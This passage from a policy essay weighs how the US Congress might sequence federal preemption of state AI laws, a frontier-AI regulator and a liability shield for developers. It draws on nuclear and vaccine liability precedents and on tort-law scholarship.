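Under OpenAI's proposal, mandatory testing would begin only when CAISI was capable of it, while preemption would come with the federal framework "in place". If "in place" means when Congress passes the law, the states could lose their powers years before any mandatory test. Anthropic's more cautious plan opposes preemption unless Congress enacts a federal system at least as strong as the best measures in its framework, and even then would preempt only narrow functions. But a strong system could take years to start working after Congress enacts it, so Anthropic's condition should also require the system to be operating.

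The Great American AI Act's three-year limit on preemption would at least keep a gap from lasting forever. But if the tests took longer than three years to develop, preemption could run its full term without them. Congress might then extend the limit, as it repeatedly extended the nuclear liability cap.

Khan also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors. Governments usually rely on private assessors when they have too many products to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be able to start sooner, and developers wouldn't be paying them.

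### Why an early shield would be worse than early preemption

A liability shield could also take effect the day the president signed it. Starting it too early would probably do more damage, because lawsuits put much more money at stake than the state laws do. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the liability cap in the earlier example cut the company's reward for taking a safety measure from $100 million to $5 million.

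Suppose the accident risks in that example are yearly and the safety measure costs $50 million a year. Without the cap, the company takes the measure. If Congress enacts the cap immediately and the agency needs three years to write a rule requiring the measure, the company skips it for three years. Society saves $50 million a year in precautions but loses $500 million a year in expected harm, for a net loss of $1.35 billion over the three years. For five such companies, the loss is $6.75 billion, even if the agency eventually writes a perfect rule.

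Some of the harm could continue after the agency was ready. A developer might publish a model's weights in the first year, and people could still be using copies ten years later. If the shield covered every model released while it was in force, the victims of a model that no official had examined might never be able to sue.

Granting a shield early also removes a reason to finish building the regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission did not adopt a clear limit for reactor cooling until sixteen years after the industry got its liability protection. Vaccine manufacturers kept their shield even after the government's task force on safer vaccines lapsed.

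### Building the regulator first

One way to avoid the gap is to leave tort law unchanged while the government builds an agency. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024) would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, but they think lawsuits can fill in until regulation exists and support it afterward. Developers already owe reasonable care to anyone they could foreseeably harm. For example, if a company asks its model to write a computer worm as a test and the worm escapes, the owners of the damaged computers may be able to sue.

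Lawsuits can also adapt to a new model without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Lawsuits would help a young agency enforce those rules, too. Courts often treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that expects to hide a breach from inspectors still has to worry about what a lawsuit might uncover. Following the rules usually isn't enough to escape liability, which gives companies a reason to do more than a weak rule requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore advise legislators to be careful about letting compliance protect a developer from liability.

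They also recognize that tort law is a poor defense against the worst dangers, partly because, as Shavell argued, victims may be unable to trace the harm and a company can't pay more than it has. A court may also decide that the developer could not have foreseen a criminal's misuse of its model. Cases can take years or decades, and most settle before a judge makes any new law.

So keeping lawsuits for a few years might achieve little. If so, developers would gain little from a shield, and Congress could not expect much regulation in exchange for it. If lawsuits do frighten developers, Congress could get a great deal of regulation in exchange for a shield, but removing the lawsuits before the regulator works would do real damage. In both cases Congress would do better to build the regulator first.

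The harder objection is political. Warner's bill offered developers no shield, and it failed, which suggests that a bill with nothing in it for the industry or its allies will have trouble passing. One objection was enough to block it, though, so its failure doesn't show that most senators opposed it.

### Enacting both together

In 1957 Senator Clinton Anderson used the nuclear industry's need for liability protection to get public hearings and published safety reports. In 1986 vaccine manufacturers accepted new record-keeping duties in the same law that limited lawsuits against them. Congress might similarly get frontier developers to accept a licensing agency by offering them a liability shield.

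In both earlier cases, however, an agency was already issuing licenses when Congress added the shield. A single AI law that created both would start with an agency that had no tests and few staff, while the shield could take effect immediately. Congress would also be trading away lawsuits for safety conditions that nobody had written yet.

Developers may not need a shield to accept regulation. OpenAI's blueprint accepts mandatory testing and opposes blanket safe harbors. Anthropic goes further and would not let compliance with federal rules create immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption in the developer's favor. The companies risk little by taking these positions while Congress is doing nothing, and OpenAI had endorsed Illinois's shield only two months earlier. But General Electric threatened to stop building a reactor without liability protection, whereas AI companies have kept releasing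 models.

Cruz asked for federal standards that dealt with state AI laws, and the draft he was negotiating would have overridden those laws. Preemption may therefore be a better concession than a liability shield, since Congress could offer it in return for a strong regulator without limiting injured people's lawsuits. Congress should still delay preemption until the regulator can do the states' job.

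### Refusing a shield altogether

Europe regulates frontier developers without protecting them from lawsuits, and Shavell's work generally supports using both regulation and liability. The AI industry also has a weaker claim to protection than vaccine manufacturers had in 1986, because lawsuits haven't driven frontier developers out of the market.

A country that refuses a shield gives up an extra incentive for companies to follow the rules, the threat of losing their protection, and has to rely on the agency's inspections and fines instead. Without a shield, large damages for harm that careful developers could not have prevented might also drive useful products off the market, particularly models with downloadable weights.

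Congress could respond if that began to happen. It passed the vaccine act two years after the 1984 shortage of DTP vaccine. That was slow for the families affected, but much quicker than it has been to reconsider the nuclear cap. Mistakenly refusing a shield is probably easier to correct than mistakenly granting one, because companies that already have legal protection will lobby to keep it.

### A shield that waits for the regulator

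Congress could also enact the regulator and the shield in one law but delay the shield until the regulator was ready. The FRONTIER Act delays a duty in a similar way, since developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after Commerce had licensed one. Delaying the shield would be safer than delaying the industry's duties, because if the agency never became ready, injured people would keep their current right to sue.

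Congress would have to define "ready" in terms that a court could check. It might require that the agency:

- have legal power to refuse a model's release, and a steady income from fees;
- have published a test and a passing threshold for each danger that the shield covers;
- have reviewed every new frontier model for a full year, on time, while developers could still be sued;
- have found most of the flaws that other government researchers had hidden in test models.

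The trial year would let the agency make its first mistakes while victims could still sue. The shield could also start at different times for different dangers. An agency might be able to test models' hacking ability years before it could measure the risk of loss of control, and developers would remain fully liable for loss of control until the agency could measure it. Each model would need its own approval after the start date, so that the shield didn't cover unreviewed models.

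This arrangement would give developers a strong interest in a capable agency. On the yearly figures used above, a company without a cap spends $50 million on the safety measure and expects to pay $100 million in damages. With the cap, it spends the same amount on safety but expects to pay $5 million in damages, so the shield saves it $95 million a year. Five companies would save $475 million a year, nearly five times the CAISI budget implied by the Great American AI Act. They could fund the whole agency through fees and keep most of the savings.

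Developers would also gain the same $475 million for each year by which the agency was declared ready too early. An agency that certified its own readiness would face pressure from them and probably from the White House, much as the Atomic Energy Commission was pressed to approve the Fermi reactor. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring a public audit from the Government Accountability Office and letting outsiders challenge the certification in court. The auditors probably could not certify readiness themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive power to an official it can remove.

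The agency could also weaken after it was certified. Congress could suspend the shield for new models whenever the agency's staff, money or testing record fell below the required level. Models the agency had already approved would keep their protection, so developers could still plan ahead. Such a rule would have mattered in 2026, when CAISI lost two directors in a few months.

Developers have their own reason to distrust a delayed shield, because a president who disliked the industry could underfund the agency or refuse to certify it. Congress could require a yearly decision on certification, with published reasons that developers could challenge in court. But a court could not make the agency competent, and developers would probably concede less in exchange for protection that might never begin.
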